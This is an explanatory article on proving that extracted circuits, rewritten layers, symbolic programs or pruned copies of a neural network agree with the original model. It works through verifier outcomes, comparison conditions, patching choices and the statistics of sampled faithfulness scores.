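# Formally verifying neural network components against the original model

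## The original model as the specification for its components

Formally verifying a neural network component means proving mathematically that a part of a trained network, or a replacement for a part, gives the same outputs as the full network over a stated set of inputs. The full network, called the *original model*, is the reference. A *component* is anything checked against it, whether a few neurons taken out of the network, a rewritten layer, a short program that imitates one of its mechanisms, or a compressed copy of the whole. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand, extract components to study them. Engineers make smaller copies so that a network runs faster or on cheaper hardware. Both groups need to know whether the component still behaves like the original model.

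### Why most networks have no written specification

Formal verification of ordinary software starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Neural networks usually lack one because people train them when they have examples of inputs and outputs but no general procedure for turning the inputs into the outputs.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes one exception, ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. Its network is a collision-avoidance controller for aircraft. It takes five measurements relating the aircraft to an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and outputs one of five advisories, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". The software's designers wrote down nine properties for it to satisfy. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder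 is directly ahead and approaching. This property can be translated into ranges for the five measurements and a constraint on the output because each measurement means something on its own.

The brightness of a single pixel does not. Nobody can list, as inequalities over pixel values, the images that show a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues point to a second gap, on the input side: a specification should cover only the inputs that the network will meet in use, and in most cases no mathematical definition of that set exists. The common workaround is to draw a small region around each of many known examples x̂ and to require that the output f(x) barely change inside it:

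‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

This property, *robustness*, is worth proving, but it falls far short of describing the task. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) objects that such regions cover only a tiny part of the input data. It also describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which people use machine learning because they cannot define the task, but verification requires that definition. According to *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022), writing a proper specification by hand is no easier than programming the solution directly.

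That paper proposes using patterns of neuron activation, mined from the network and its training data, as the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) instead trains a second network to stand in for the missing definition, using a different dataset so that the two networks do not share systematic errors. However, the second network will have its own errors, and it has no written specification either.

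### Using the network itself

A component check needs much less. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, call the problem of specifying what a network should do "at most partially solved", but count equivalence to a reference network among the properties that are comparatively easy to formalize. Anyone can run the original model on any input and read off the output that the component has to match, without knowing whether that output is the right one. For a network f with a single output and a component c, the claim to prove is

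|c(x) − f(x)| ≤ δ for every x in D

Here D is the *domain*, the stated set of inputs over which the claim holds, and δ is the *tolerance*, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. Networks with many outputs need a more careful condition based on the same idea.

Using the original model as the specification settles which outputs are correct, but somebody still has to choose the set of inputs, D, that the proof covers. There is still no definition of the inputs the network will receive in use. For example, a proof over small regions around a hundred photographs holds only within those regions.

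Software testers have long worked in a similar way. They sometimes cannot determine the expected result of a test, which they call the test oracle problem. ISTQB's *Certified Tester AI-Testing Syllabus* (2026), the course outline of an international body that certifies testers, offers back-to-back testing as a practical solution. The tester feeds the same inputs to the system under test and to an alternative version of it, and looks for differences. This method needs no expected results, but it covers only the inputs the tester runs.

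Chip designers use formal proofs to check an implementation against a reference. They describe a chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, and software translates the description into logic gates, which later tools and hand edits change. Designers can rerun their old test cases on the final gates, but this only catches errors that those cases expose. Equivalence checkers instead prove that the gates and the description behave identically in all relevant cases. Verifying a network component against the original model applies the same idea, with a trained model as the reference.

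### What counts as a component

The component closest to the original model is a *circuit*, which consists of some of the network's neurons, filters, attention heads or connections, with the rest switched off or held at fixed values. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) extract circuits from image classifiers and check each against the full classifier over continuous regions of images.

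A component can also be a replacement for a block, one of the repeated layers of a transformer (the architecture behind current language models). In the single-author preprint *BlockCert*, Andric (2025) rewrites such blocks in an explicit format that a small interpreter can replay. The rewritten blocks in the experiments copy the original weights, so almost nothing should change. The mean error on GPT-2 small, measured with two prompts, was about 0.00000023. Andric attaches a certificate to each block, but it records errors measured on particular prompts and is not a proof about other inputs.

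Replacing a mechanism with a symbolic program is more ambitious. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026), another single-author preprint, replaces attention heads with short programs that select positions in the text using each token's identity and position. One task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. Somani accepts a program when the resulting choice between the two marks is exact for every input in a complete finite list, even if the program's attention pattern differs from that of the head it replaces.

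Lastly, the component may be a compressed copy of the entire network. Engineers often prune a network by deleting weights or neurons that seem to matter little, then retrain what remains. Teuber and colleagues compare networks before and after pruning, including particle-jet classifiers made for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. A *surrogate* is a simpler stand-in, either a small network or a program, built to imitate a component.

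### ReLU units, verifiers and their three outcomes

Much of the work on proofs concerns networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It therefore has two phases: inactive, when z is negative and the output is zero, and active, when z is positive and the output is z. Once the phase of every unit is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula, whose largest value over a region with flat sides is easy to compute. The difficulty is that n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases.

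A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a condition on its inputs and a condition on its outputs, and searches for an input that meets the first condition and breaks the second. Marabou and α,β-CROWN are two examples. In a component check, an input breaks the output condition when original and component differ by more than the tolerance. The search can end in three ways:

- Proof. The verifier establishes that no such input exists, so agreement holds throughout the domain, including at the infinitely many points that nobody ran.
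- Counterexample. The verifier returns an input on which the two disagree by more than δ. Anyone can confirm it by running both.
- Unknown. The verifier stops with neither.

A verifier is *sound* if it never claims to have proved something false. A sound verifier is also *complete* if it always decides the question, given enough time. As Hadad and colleagues note, exact answers are possible when the network and the conditions are piecewise linear, as they are with ReLU units, but in practice tools often relax the problem to save time. When a ReLU unit could be either active or inactive, the tool encloses its possible outputs in a larger, simpler shape. Any limit that holds for the shape also holds for the unit, so the method stays sound. But the shape also contains outputs that no input produces, so the resulting limit can be too loose to decide the question. The tool can then split the input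 domain into smaller pieces, or treat the unit's active and inactive cases separately, and try again.

Somani's proofs are sound only for the circuit in exact arithmetic. The program that runs on a computer rounds its numbers, so Somani uses separate tests to guard against a mismatch between the two.

### A worked example

Take an original model with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9)

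The domain is every x from 0 to 1, and the tolerance is 0.2. The circuit keeps the first unit and switches off the second, so c(x) = ReLU(x).

Suppose someone tests the circuit at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The outputs of f and c are identical at all four points. But all four lie below 0.9, where the second unit outputs zero, so the test never activates the part of the network that the circuit leaves out.

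A verifier can check this by cases. The first unit appears in both f and c and cancels, which leaves a difference of 5·ReLU(x − 0.9). For x from 0 to 0.9, the second unit is inactive and the difference is 0. For x from 0.9 to 1, the unit is active and the difference is 5x − 4.5, which rises to a maximum of 0.5 at x = 1. This exceeds the tolerance, so the verifier returns x = 1 as a counterexample. Running both functions at that input confirms the result, with f(1) = 1.5 and c(1) = 1.

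Setting 5x − 4.5 equal to the tolerance of 0.2 gives x = 0.94. The difference never exceeds 0.2 on the domain from 0 to 0.94, so the verifier returns a proof there, and every input above 0.94 is a counterexample. Raising the tolerance to 0.5 would give a proof on the full domain. The same circuit can pass or fail depending on the domain and tolerance, so a claim that it "matches the model" cannot be checked unless it states both.

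On the domain from 0 to 0.94, f and c agree within the tolerance of 0.2, but a cruder verifier that bounds the two functions separately can't prove it. It finds that c lies between 0 and 0.94. The first unit of f lies in the same range and the second term adds at most 0.2, so f lies between 0 and 1.14. From these ranges alone, the difference could be as large as 1.14. The ranges therefore don't prove agreement, but they don't give a real counterexample either, because f reaches 1.14 only at x = 0.94 and c reaches 0 only at x = 0. A candidate counterexample like this, which disappears when the real networks are run, is called *spurious*. The verifier is sound, but it is incomplete because it has to return "unknown" for a true claim.

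Somani reports an unknown result on a question about robustness rather than agreement. Somani tested whether small changes to the last internal vector of a transformer with roughly 8,000 parameters could alter its choice of closing quotation mark or bracket. For one retrained copy, the answer was unknown on both tasks. On 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, the permitted changes crossed a boundary between two linear pieces of the model's normalization step (which rescales internal values), and the proof method could not handle the crossing. Somani found no input on which the choice changed, and the method proved robustness on the same queries for a retrained model without the normalization step. The unknown results came from the combination of architecture and proof method, and were not evidence that the decision was fragile.

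### Faithful components inherit faults

Agreement with the original model doesn't show that the original behaves well. Suppose the developers of f wanted it to return its input unchanged, but training mistakenly produced the steep rise above 0.9. At x = 1, the circuit then gives the correct output, but the verifier reports a counterexample because that output differs from f's incorrect one. An exact copy of f, including the mistake, would pass on the whole domain with a tolerance of zero.

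How much of a fault must survive follows from the triangle inequality. If a component stays within δ of the original at two inputs x and x′, then

|c(x) − c(x′)| ≥ |f(x) − f(x′)| − 2δ

When a tiny change to an input makes the original's output jump by much more than 2δ, the component's output has to jump too. Cordeiro and colleagues note that even the most accurate image classifiers can give a different answer after a change to the pixels that no person would notice. A component that agrees closely with such a classifier on both versions of the image has the same weakness, and it reproduces that weakness more exactly when the tolerance is tighter.

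For back-to-back testing, ISTQB advises that the two systems should ideally share no software components, since a shared defect would make their outputs match while both are wrong. A circuit can't be independent of the original model because it consists of the original's own parts, and a compressed copy usually starts from the original's weights. Chip designers have the same problem, so they test the reference description separately before comparing anything with it. A trained network lacks a specification to test it against, except where someone can write down at least a few properties it should have, as the ACAS Xu engineers did.

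## Stating when a component agrees with the whole model

In the worked example, the original model is f(x) = ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(x − 0.9) and the circuit keeps only the first unit. One true claim about them is that, with the second unit's output set to zero, the circuit's output differs from the original's by at most 0.2 for every x from 0 to 0.94. A claim like this has five parts:

- the component, here the first unit
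- the domain, here 0 to 0.94
- the output comparison, here the numerical difference
- the tolerance, here 0.2
- the values given to everything outside the component, here zero

Changing any of the five produces a different claim, which may be false even if the original was true. The worked example showed this for the domain and the tolerance.

Whether the circuit agrees with the original can also depend on how their outputs are compared. Suppose the output feeds an alarm that goes off when the output exceeds 0.5. The circuit and the original give identical outputs up to x = 0.9, and beyond that both outputs exceed 0.5, so they trigger the alarm on the same inputs from 0 to 1. If the alarm's threshold is 1.2 instead, the original triggers it for every x above 0.95 and the circuit never does.

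As for the component, one might expect a circuit that keeps more of the network to agree better. Hadad and colleagues give a counterexample with three units, the last of which simply passes the input on:

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

On the domain from 0 to 1, the third unit alone matches g exactly, because the first two cancel. If we restore the first unit while the second stays at zero, the circuit computes 2x, which differs from g by as much as 1.

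### Comparing the outputs

A classifier gives each class a raw score, its *logit*, and predicts the class with the highest logit. A language model does the same for the next token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). Because there are many logits to compare, "the same output" can reasonably mean several things.

The most direct one applies the tolerance to every output:

|cᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x)| ≤ δ for every output i and every x in D

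Hadad and colleagues define agreement through a general distance between the two lists of outputs, which includes this condition. In their main experiments on classifiers, they bound only the logit of the correct class, which is a much weaker requirement. If the original gives the correct class a logit of 3 and another class a logit of 1, and the circuit gives them 3 and 5, the difference on the correct class is zero, but the circuit predicts the other class. When they instead bounded every logit of a 31-neuron digit classifier, the average circuit grew from about 16 neurons to about 28, even though they had doubled the tolerance from 2 to 4.

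It is hard to judge the size of a logit tolerance without converting it to probabilities. Classifiers make this conversion with the softmax function:

softmaxᵢ(f(x)) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Adding δ to one logit multiplies the odds of that class against any other by exp(δ). For circuits checked over regions of images, Hadad and colleagues allow a difference of 2 on handwritten digits, a factor of about 7.4, and a difference of 5 on traffic signs, a factor of about 148. Their tolerance for TaxiNet, a network that estimates a control value for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway, is easier to interpret because it equals the network's root-mean-square error, 0.92. The circuit's output can therefore differ from the network's by no more than the network's typical error.

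For a classifier, people may care only about the predicted class. Teuber and colleagues use the name *Top-1 equivalence* for the condition

argmaxᵢ cᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) for every x in D

where argmax picks out the output with the highest score. There is no tolerance here. Hadad and colleagues also tried a version with a safety margin, in which the winning class had to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up. They compared only those two classes, so a third could still overtake both.

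Top-1 equivalence is usually too strict for a compressed network on a large domain. Teuber and colleagues argue that pruning always changes some of a network's classifications, so a proof over a large part of the input space is typically impossible. They propose requiring the same class only where the original is confident. For a threshold τ of at least 0.5, the condition is

argmaxᵢ cᵢ(x) = argmaxᵢ fᵢ(x) for every x in D with maxᵢ softmaxᵢ(f(x)) ≥ τ

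Confidence is measured only on the original network. Teuber and colleagues justify this by noting that people already trust the original. The component only has to choose the same class, so its confidence can be 51% where the original's is 95%.

Softmax is not piecewise linear, so they replace the threshold with a condition on logits. If class i has a probability of at least τ, its logit must lead that of every other class j by a minimum amount:

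fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ≥ ln(τ / (1 − τ))

This follows because the other classes together have a probability of at most 1 − τ, so none of them can exceed that. At τ = 0.9 the minimum lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. With two classes the two conditions are equivalent. With ten classes, an input can satisfy the logit condition at a confidence of only 0.5, if the other nine classes share the remaining probability equally. A proof that uses the logit condition therefore also covers some inputs below the confidence threshold, which keeps it sound but makes it harder to obtain.

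This kind of claim is also empty if the original never reaches a confidence of τ anywhere in the domain, because every component then passes. Teuber and colleagues acknowledge the problem and refer to work on calibration, which trains networks so that their stated confidence matches how often they are right.

Somani narrows the comparison in another way, by choosing a small set T of candidate tokens and ignoring all the others. The *projected decision* of a network F is the candidate with the highest logit:

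d_T(F, x) = argmax over t in T of F_t(x)

For the quotation task, T contains the single and double quotation marks. A circuit agrees with the original in this sense if d_T(c, x) = d_T(f, x) for every x in D.

### Which comparisons imply which

The table gives invented logits for one prompt. The original's highest logit is for the single quotation mark, narrowly ahead of the word "the".

| Network | Single mark | Double mark | "the" | Every logit within 0.1 | Same top token | Same projected decision |
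|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.90 | | | |
| Component A | 2.95 | 1.00 | 2.98 | yes | no | yes |
| Component B | 9.00 | 1.00 | 2.90 | no | yes | yes |
| Component C | 3.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 | no | no | yes |

Components A and B show that neither numerical closeness nor Top-1 equivalence implies the other. Teuber and colleagues likewise found pairs of networks that were numerically close but not Top-1 equivalent on some region. All three components would pass the confidence-based condition on this prompt at a threshold of 0.9, because the original gives the single mark a probability of only 49%.

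Numerical closeness does protect the predicted class where the original's lead is large enough. In the worst case, the winner's logit falls by δ and a rival's rises by δ, so the lead shrinks by 2δ. The component must therefore choose the same class wherever the original leads by more than 2δ. It follows that a tolerance of δ on every logit implies confidence-based equivalence whenever

ln(τ / (1 − τ)) > 2δ

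For a tolerance of 1, any threshold above about 88% is enough. Hadad and colleagues used a tolerance of 4 when they bounded every logit. That guarantees that the component predicts the same class only where the original model's top logit leads by more than 8, which corresponds to a threshold of about 99.97%.

Top-1 equivalence on a domain implies confidence-based equivalence on that domain at every threshold, because confidence-based equivalence requires agreement on only some of the same inputs. For the same reason, a proof at one threshold also holds at any higher threshold, but not necessarily at a lower one.

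Top-1 equivalence implies the same projected decision only on inputs where the top token is one of the candidates. If both networks rank "the" first, they may still rank the two quotation marks in opposite orders. Agreement on the projected decision implies none of the other three conditions. For example, component C fails numerical closeness and Top-1 equivalence on this prompt. If the original's logit for the single mark were 9 instead of 3, the original would be more than 99% confident in that mark while component C would still rank "the" first, so component C would also fail confidence-based equivalence.

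Every one of these comparisons can hold while users see different behaviour, unless the tolerance on every logit is zero:

- Within a numerical tolerance, the predicted class can flip wherever two classes are nearly tied.
- Under Top-1 equivalence, the probabilities can change a great deal. A hospital that sends every prediction below 90% confidence to a doctor would notice, and so would anyone who lets a language model draw its next token at random according to the probabilities.
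- Under confidence-based equivalence, the component can do anything at all where the original is unsure, including choosing another class with great confidence.
- Under projected agreement, a language model can write something other than a quotation mark.

Somani doesn't claim agreement over the full vocabulary. This limit matters because Somani's modified GPT-2-scale model made the required choice between the two marks on all 1,280 listed prompts, but its perplexity on ordinary web text rose from 24.67 to 25.57. The higher perplexity means that the modified model was slightly worse at predicting that text.

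### The values outside the circuit

To run a circuit, researchers fix the activations (the outputs of the units) outside it to chosen values, which determines what the rest of the network contributes. This is called *patching*. The notation c(x | a) denotes the circuit's output on input x when the outside activations have the values a.

The simplest value to give activations outside the component is zero. Critics call this arbitrary because the network may never produce zeros there in normal use. A common alternative is each activation's average over a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues, for example, estimate these averages from 100 randomly chosen training examples.

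In the running example, the term outside the circuit is 5·ReLU(x − 0.9), which contributes between 0 and 0.5. With zero patching, the worst difference on the domain from 0 to 1 is 0.5, at x = 1. The term is active only on the last tenth of the domain, where it averages 0.25, so its average over the whole domain is 0.025. Patching to the average therefore gives

c(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.025

and the worst difference, again at x = 1, falls to 0.475. With a tolerance of 0.48, the circuit passes under average patching and fails under zero patching. But below x = 0.9, where zero patching was exact, average patching is off by 0.025. On the domain from 0 to 0.9 with a tolerance of 0.01, the results are reversed. The sample matters as well. Someone who estimated the average from the inputs 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 would get zero, and the two methods would coincide.

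No constant makes the claim true at a tolerance of 0.2 on the full domain. The best constant contribution is 0.25, halfway between the extremes, and it leaves a worst-case difference of 0.25.

Hadad and colleagues define two conditions that treat patching differently. The first, *input robustness*, fixes the outside activations at one set of values a and lets the input vary over a region:

‖c(x | a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in D

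In their definition, D is a union of small regions around chosen examples. The results above for zero and average patching are both checks of input robustness.

*Patching robustness* fixes the inputs and varies what happens outside the circuit. Let A(D) be the set of outside activations that the original model produces on inputs in D. For each reference input xⱼ, the condition is

‖c(xⱼ | a) − f(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ for every a in A(D)

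The values in a must all come from the same input. A verifier that lets each outside unit vary separately over its own range checks a stronger condition.

At the reference input x = 0.5, the original model outputs 0.5. When D runs from 0 to 1, the outside term can contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, so the patched circuit's output ranges from 0.5 to 1 and differs from the original's by up to 0.5. Patching robustness therefore fails at any tolerance below 0.5. With zero patching, the circuit matched the original exactly at this input, but only because the missing unit happens to output zero there.

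The result depends on the region the outside values come from. If D runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, the missing unit is always inactive and the circuit passes with a tolerance of zero. In their patching experiments, Hadad and colleagues take the outside activations from images in a small neighbourhood of the reference image. Passing such a check shows that the circuit tolerates outside activations from near-copies of the image, but not that it tolerates activations from a picture of something else.

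Neither input robustness nor patching robustness implies the other. With the outside contribution fixed at 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.25, the example circuit is input-robust from 0 to 1, but at x = 0.5 it is not patching-robust over the same region. The reverse happens on the region from 0.94 to 0.96, with a tolerance of 0.1 and a reference input of 0.95. The outside term contributes between 0.2 and 0.3 on this region and 0.25 at the reference input, so patching robustness holds with a worst difference of 0.05. Input robustness fails under zero patching, which is off by at least 0.2 throughout the region because the missing unit never produces zero there.

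The two conditions can also be combined into a stronger one, in which the input and the outside activations vary independently:

‖c(x | a) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in D and every a in A(D′)

Here D′ is the region that supplies the outside activations. A circuit can pass the separate checks for input robustness and patching robustness but fail this one. In the running example, suppose that both regions span 0 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.25. Input robustness holds when the outside contribution is fixed at 0.25, and patching robustness holds at the reference input 0.95. But at x = 0 with outside activations taken from x = 1, the circuit returns 0.5 and the original returns 0, a difference larger than the tolerance.

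Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts to a circuit never breaks the combined condition if two assumptions hold. The first is that D′ contains D. The second is that whenever some units take their values from one input and other units from another, a single input in D′ produces the whole combination. The second assumption is demanding, and it fails for the three-unit network g, whose first two units always have equal values. The third unit alone satisfies the combined condition exactly. But when the first unit is added back, it takes its value from the input x while the second takes its value from another input x′, and the circuit computes 2x − x′ instead of x.

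Even the combined condition can be satisfied by a circuit that explains nothing. In one run on the digit classifier, the search removed every part of the network and the empty circuit still passed. Hadad and colleagues excluded this case from their results as vacuous. The definition explains how it can happen. When everything lies outside the circuit, the patched network simply returns the original's output on the other input, so the condition becomes

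‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every x in D and x′ in D′

The empty circuit passes whenever the original model's output varies by no more than the tolerance across the two regions. A circuit's pass is therefore informative only if the empty circuit would fail at the same tolerance.

### Matching a program instead of the original

In the July 2026 version of the preprint, Somani defines four properties of a circuit. The reference is a symbolic program P, which returns the required candidate token for each prompt. The domain D is a finite list of prompts, and deleted connections contribute zero.

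- Projected equivalence: the circuit makes the program's choice on every prompt, so d_T(c, x) = P(x) for every x in D.
- Invariance: if two prompts differ only in ways that are declared irrelevant to the task, the circuit makes the same choice on both.
- Edge necessity: for every connection e in the circuit, there is at least one prompt in D on which deleting e changes the circuit's choice.
- Robustness at the final internal layer: the circuit's choice survives every change of at most ε to each entry of the last internal vector, from which the network computes its logits.

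If the program gives the same answer to both prompts in every related pair, projected equivalence implies invariance. The converse is false, because a circuit that always chooses the single mark is invariant but wrong on half of a balanced list.

Edge necessity needs only one prompt per connection, whereas the other properties must hold on every prompt. It also considers deleting only one connection at a time. Two connections that cancel each other, like the first two units of g, can each be necessary even though deleting both changes nothing, so Somani does not claim that a circuit with this property is the smallest possible. The property also does not show that the full model needs the connection, because the model may have another route to the same choice.

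The robustness condition has an exact solution when the network computes its logits directly from the last internal vector r, without a normalization step in between. Each candidate's logit is then a weighted sum of the entries of r plus a constant. Let u_y and u_t be the weights for the chosen candidate y and a rival t, and let m be the lead of y over t. Changing every entry of r by at most ε can reduce the lead by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights, written ‖u_y − u_t‖₁. The choice is therefore safe exactly when

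m > ε·‖u_y − u_t‖₁ for every rival t

If the weights differ by 3 in one entry and by −2 in another, the absolute differences sum to 5, so a lead of 0.1 is safe for any ε below 0.02.

We can infer little from this proof about changes to the prompt. Replacing a word may move the last internal vector much further than ε, and many of the vectors the proof covers may not correspond to any prompt. The condition also differs from Hadad and colleagues' input robustness, despite the similar name. They compare the circuit with the original model across a region of inputs, while Somani compares the circuit's choice with its own choice before the change to the vector.

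The original model f appears in none of Somani's four properties. Matching it is a separate condition, which Somani states for circuits that are meant to preserve the full model:

d_T(c, x) = d_T(f, x) for every x in D

A circuit fitted only to the program is not guaranteed to agree with the whole model. Somani calls such a circuit a "task circuit" and notes that it may not be the mechanism the unmodified model uses.

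Suppose the original chooses the wrong quotation mark on 3 of 128 prompts. A circuit that matches the program on all 128 disagrees with the original on exactly those 3, so no circuit can satisfy projected equivalence and also match the original on every prompt. If the original makes no mistakes on the list, the two conditions are equivalent. This is easy to check on a finite list by running the original on every prompt and comparing its choices with the program's.

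Even then, the agreement covers only the choices on the list. Somani does not claim that the original model's attention heads carry out the program, and the verified GPT-2-scale circuit is part of a model in which Somani had already installed a program.

Whether to check a component against the program or the original model depends on what the component is for. An engineer who wants correct quotation marks should prefer the circuit that matches the program, since it doesn't make the original's three mistakes. A researcher who wants to know why the original makes those mistakes needs a circuit that makes them too.

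## Agreement on sampled inputs

Most published circuits come without a proof. Instead, researchers run the full model on example inputs, run it again with everything outside the circuit *ablated* (switched off or patched), and report how closely the two sets of outputs match on average. They call this score *faithfulness*.

### Average scores

The most studied example is a circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2023 for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's, and divided the circuit's difference by the full model's. The same year, other researchers published the greater-than circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year, and the docstring circuit, which predicts the next parameter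 name in a Python function's documentation.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, scored all three circuits by *KL divergence*, which compares the full lists of next-token probabilities:

KL = Σₜ pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability the original model gives to token t, and qₜ is the probability the circuit gives it. The divergence is zero when the two outputs are identical. With ablation done as each task's original dataset prescribes, the divergence averaged 0.08 for the greater-than circuit, 0.59 for IOI and 1.38 for docstring. If the original model gives the next token a probability close to 1, a divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives that token a probability of about 55%.

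Newer work still reports averages. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness for a chosen measure m, such as the lead of the right answer, as

(average m of the circuit − average m with everything ablated) / (average m of the original − average m with everything ablated)

A bad circuit can score 1, the same as a perfect one, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the original model's lead is 2 on each of two prompts and 0 with everything ablated. A circuit with leads of 5 and −1 on those prompts has the same average lead, so it scores 1 despite choosing the wrong answer on the second prompt.

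### How far the score depends on the ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) reviewed seven circuit studies from 2020 to 2023 and found that no two used the same ablation method. Some studies replaced activations with averages, and others with activations from a different prompt. Both methods remove only the information that varies between prompts, so constant information, such as general grammar, still reaches the output from outside the circuit. Replacing activations with zeros removes the constant information too, which makes the test harder to pass. Miller and colleagues concluded that published scores reflect the researchers' choice of method as well as the circuit.

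Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Their circuits consist of individual connections between attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons). Many researchers test such a circuit by keeping every outgoing connection from each of its parts, including those the search rejected. This raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

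*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) rescored sets of attention heads, replacing the outputs of the heads outside each set with zeros instead of averages, and found that faithfulness varied more. In one 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set had the highest faithfulness on several languages, although removing its heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that other heads may do the same job, or that zeroing the heads outside the set may remove some that interfere with the task.

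The choice of replacement values does not always change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined a task in which the examples in the prompt teach a model to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible reduced accuracy on that task to 0% and raised accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacement values were zeros, averages or values specific to each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026) ran the experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* on six tasks and five models with zeros, then repeated them with averages and reached the same conclusions.

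Both of these studies removed the circuit and left the rest of the model running. A faithfulness test keeps the circuit and replaces the rest, which is usually far more of the network, so the choice of replacement values probably affects the result more. Evidence that a circuit matters to a task therefore seems to depend less on the ablation method than evidence that the circuit alone matches the model.

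A circuit can also pass one test and fail a stricter one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) validated its circuits by replacing the activations outside them with averages, but acknowledged that the circuits are not fully faithful under *causal scrubbing*. That test swaps in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. Meeting even one condition of causal scrubbing was much harder than passing the averaging test.

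### What a sample without failures proves

Suppose that the researchers have fixed the ablation and a definition of agreement, so that every input either passes or fails. Let p be the unknown share of inputs that fail. The probability that n independent random draws all pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A circuit that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes on all n independent draws with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability is at least 5% only if p is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So if a circuit passes on all n draws, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails on at most about 3/n of inputs. For 1,280 draws, the limit is about 0.23%.

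uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso proved a similar result for measures such as KL divergence. By their calculation, 59 independent draws are enough for the largest observed divergence to exceed the true 95th percentile with 95% probability. This agrees with the 3/n rule, since 3/59 is about 5%.

These limits cover how often a circuit fails, but not how badly. In the running example, with a tolerance of 0.2, the circuit fails only above x = 0.94, which is 6% of the domain from 0 to 1. Twenty uniform random draws have a 29% chance of missing that region. If the unit that the circuit leaves out switched on only above 0.999, even 1,280 draws would have a 28% chance of all falling below that point. If they did, the unit's weight could be 5 million instead of 5 without changing any sampled result. Only a check of the whole domain can rule out such an error, which is why Hadad and colleagues use solvers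 for circuits in image classifiers.

The calculation also requires the samples to come from the distribution the claim is about. For example, a thousand prompts built from one sentence template support a claim only about prompts from that template.

Finally, the circuit must be chosen independently of the sampled inputs. If a search covers 1,000 candidate circuits that each fail on 2% of inputs, each candidate has about a 0.6% chance of passing on all of 256 random prompts, so five or six should have perfect scores. Someone who picks one of those and applies the 3/n rule to the same prompts would wrongly conclude that it fails on at most 1.2% of inputs. The usual remedy is a separate test set. Li and Subramani, for instance, extracted circuits from 1,000 examples per task and measured accuracy on 200 others.

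### Three attempts to find an exact circuit

Somani's preprint records with unusual care what happens when a researcher keeps testing on new prompts. Before building the GPT-2-scale quotation circuit described earlier, Somani tried to find exact circuits inside the trained model for both the quotation task and a matching choice between square and curly closing brackets.

The pilot dataset was defective because its 128 rows were 16 different templates repeated eight times each. Both circuits were exact on every row. If the rows had been independent draws that were not used to fit the circuits, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 2.3%. But repeating a prompt adds no information, and the limit for 16 draws is about 17%. Somani kept the records but did not count them as evidence of generalization.

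Somani then ran three protocols, A to C, testing each circuit only once on a set of fresh prompts. Once Somani had seen the results, those prompts could be used only as development data for later circuits.

| Protocol | Prompts used to select the circuits | Fresh prompts | Quote circuit | Bracket circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 16, repeated eight times | none | exact on the 16 | exact on the 16 |
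| A | 256 | 256 | 256/256 | 247/256 |
| B | 512 | 256 | 256/256 | 255/256 |
| C | 768 | 512 | 511/512 | 512/512 |

In protocol A, the bracket circuit was exact on its 256 development prompts but failed on 9 of 256 fresh ones. For protocol B, Somani added those fresh prompts to the development data and reselected the circuit, which then failed on 1 of 256 new prompts.

Protocol C also changed the selection rule. Somani had previously preferred the circuit with the fewest connections, but the bracket circuits kept failing by one example near the decision boundary. Before running the protocol, Somani registered a new rule that ranked circuits first by worst-case margin, which is the right answer's smallest lead on any development prompt. The resulting quote circuit had 17 connections and missed one prompt, which called for a double quotation mark. The bracket circuit was right on all 512 prompts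 but had 340 connections, and because it included all 144 of the model's attention heads, it does little to show where the model makes its choice.

Fresh prompts matter because a test result influences which circuit is chosen next, even if nobody retrains on the test. If Somani had kept reselecting against protocol A's fresh prompts until a bracket circuit scored 256/256, the perfect score would have shown only that the search could fit those prompts.

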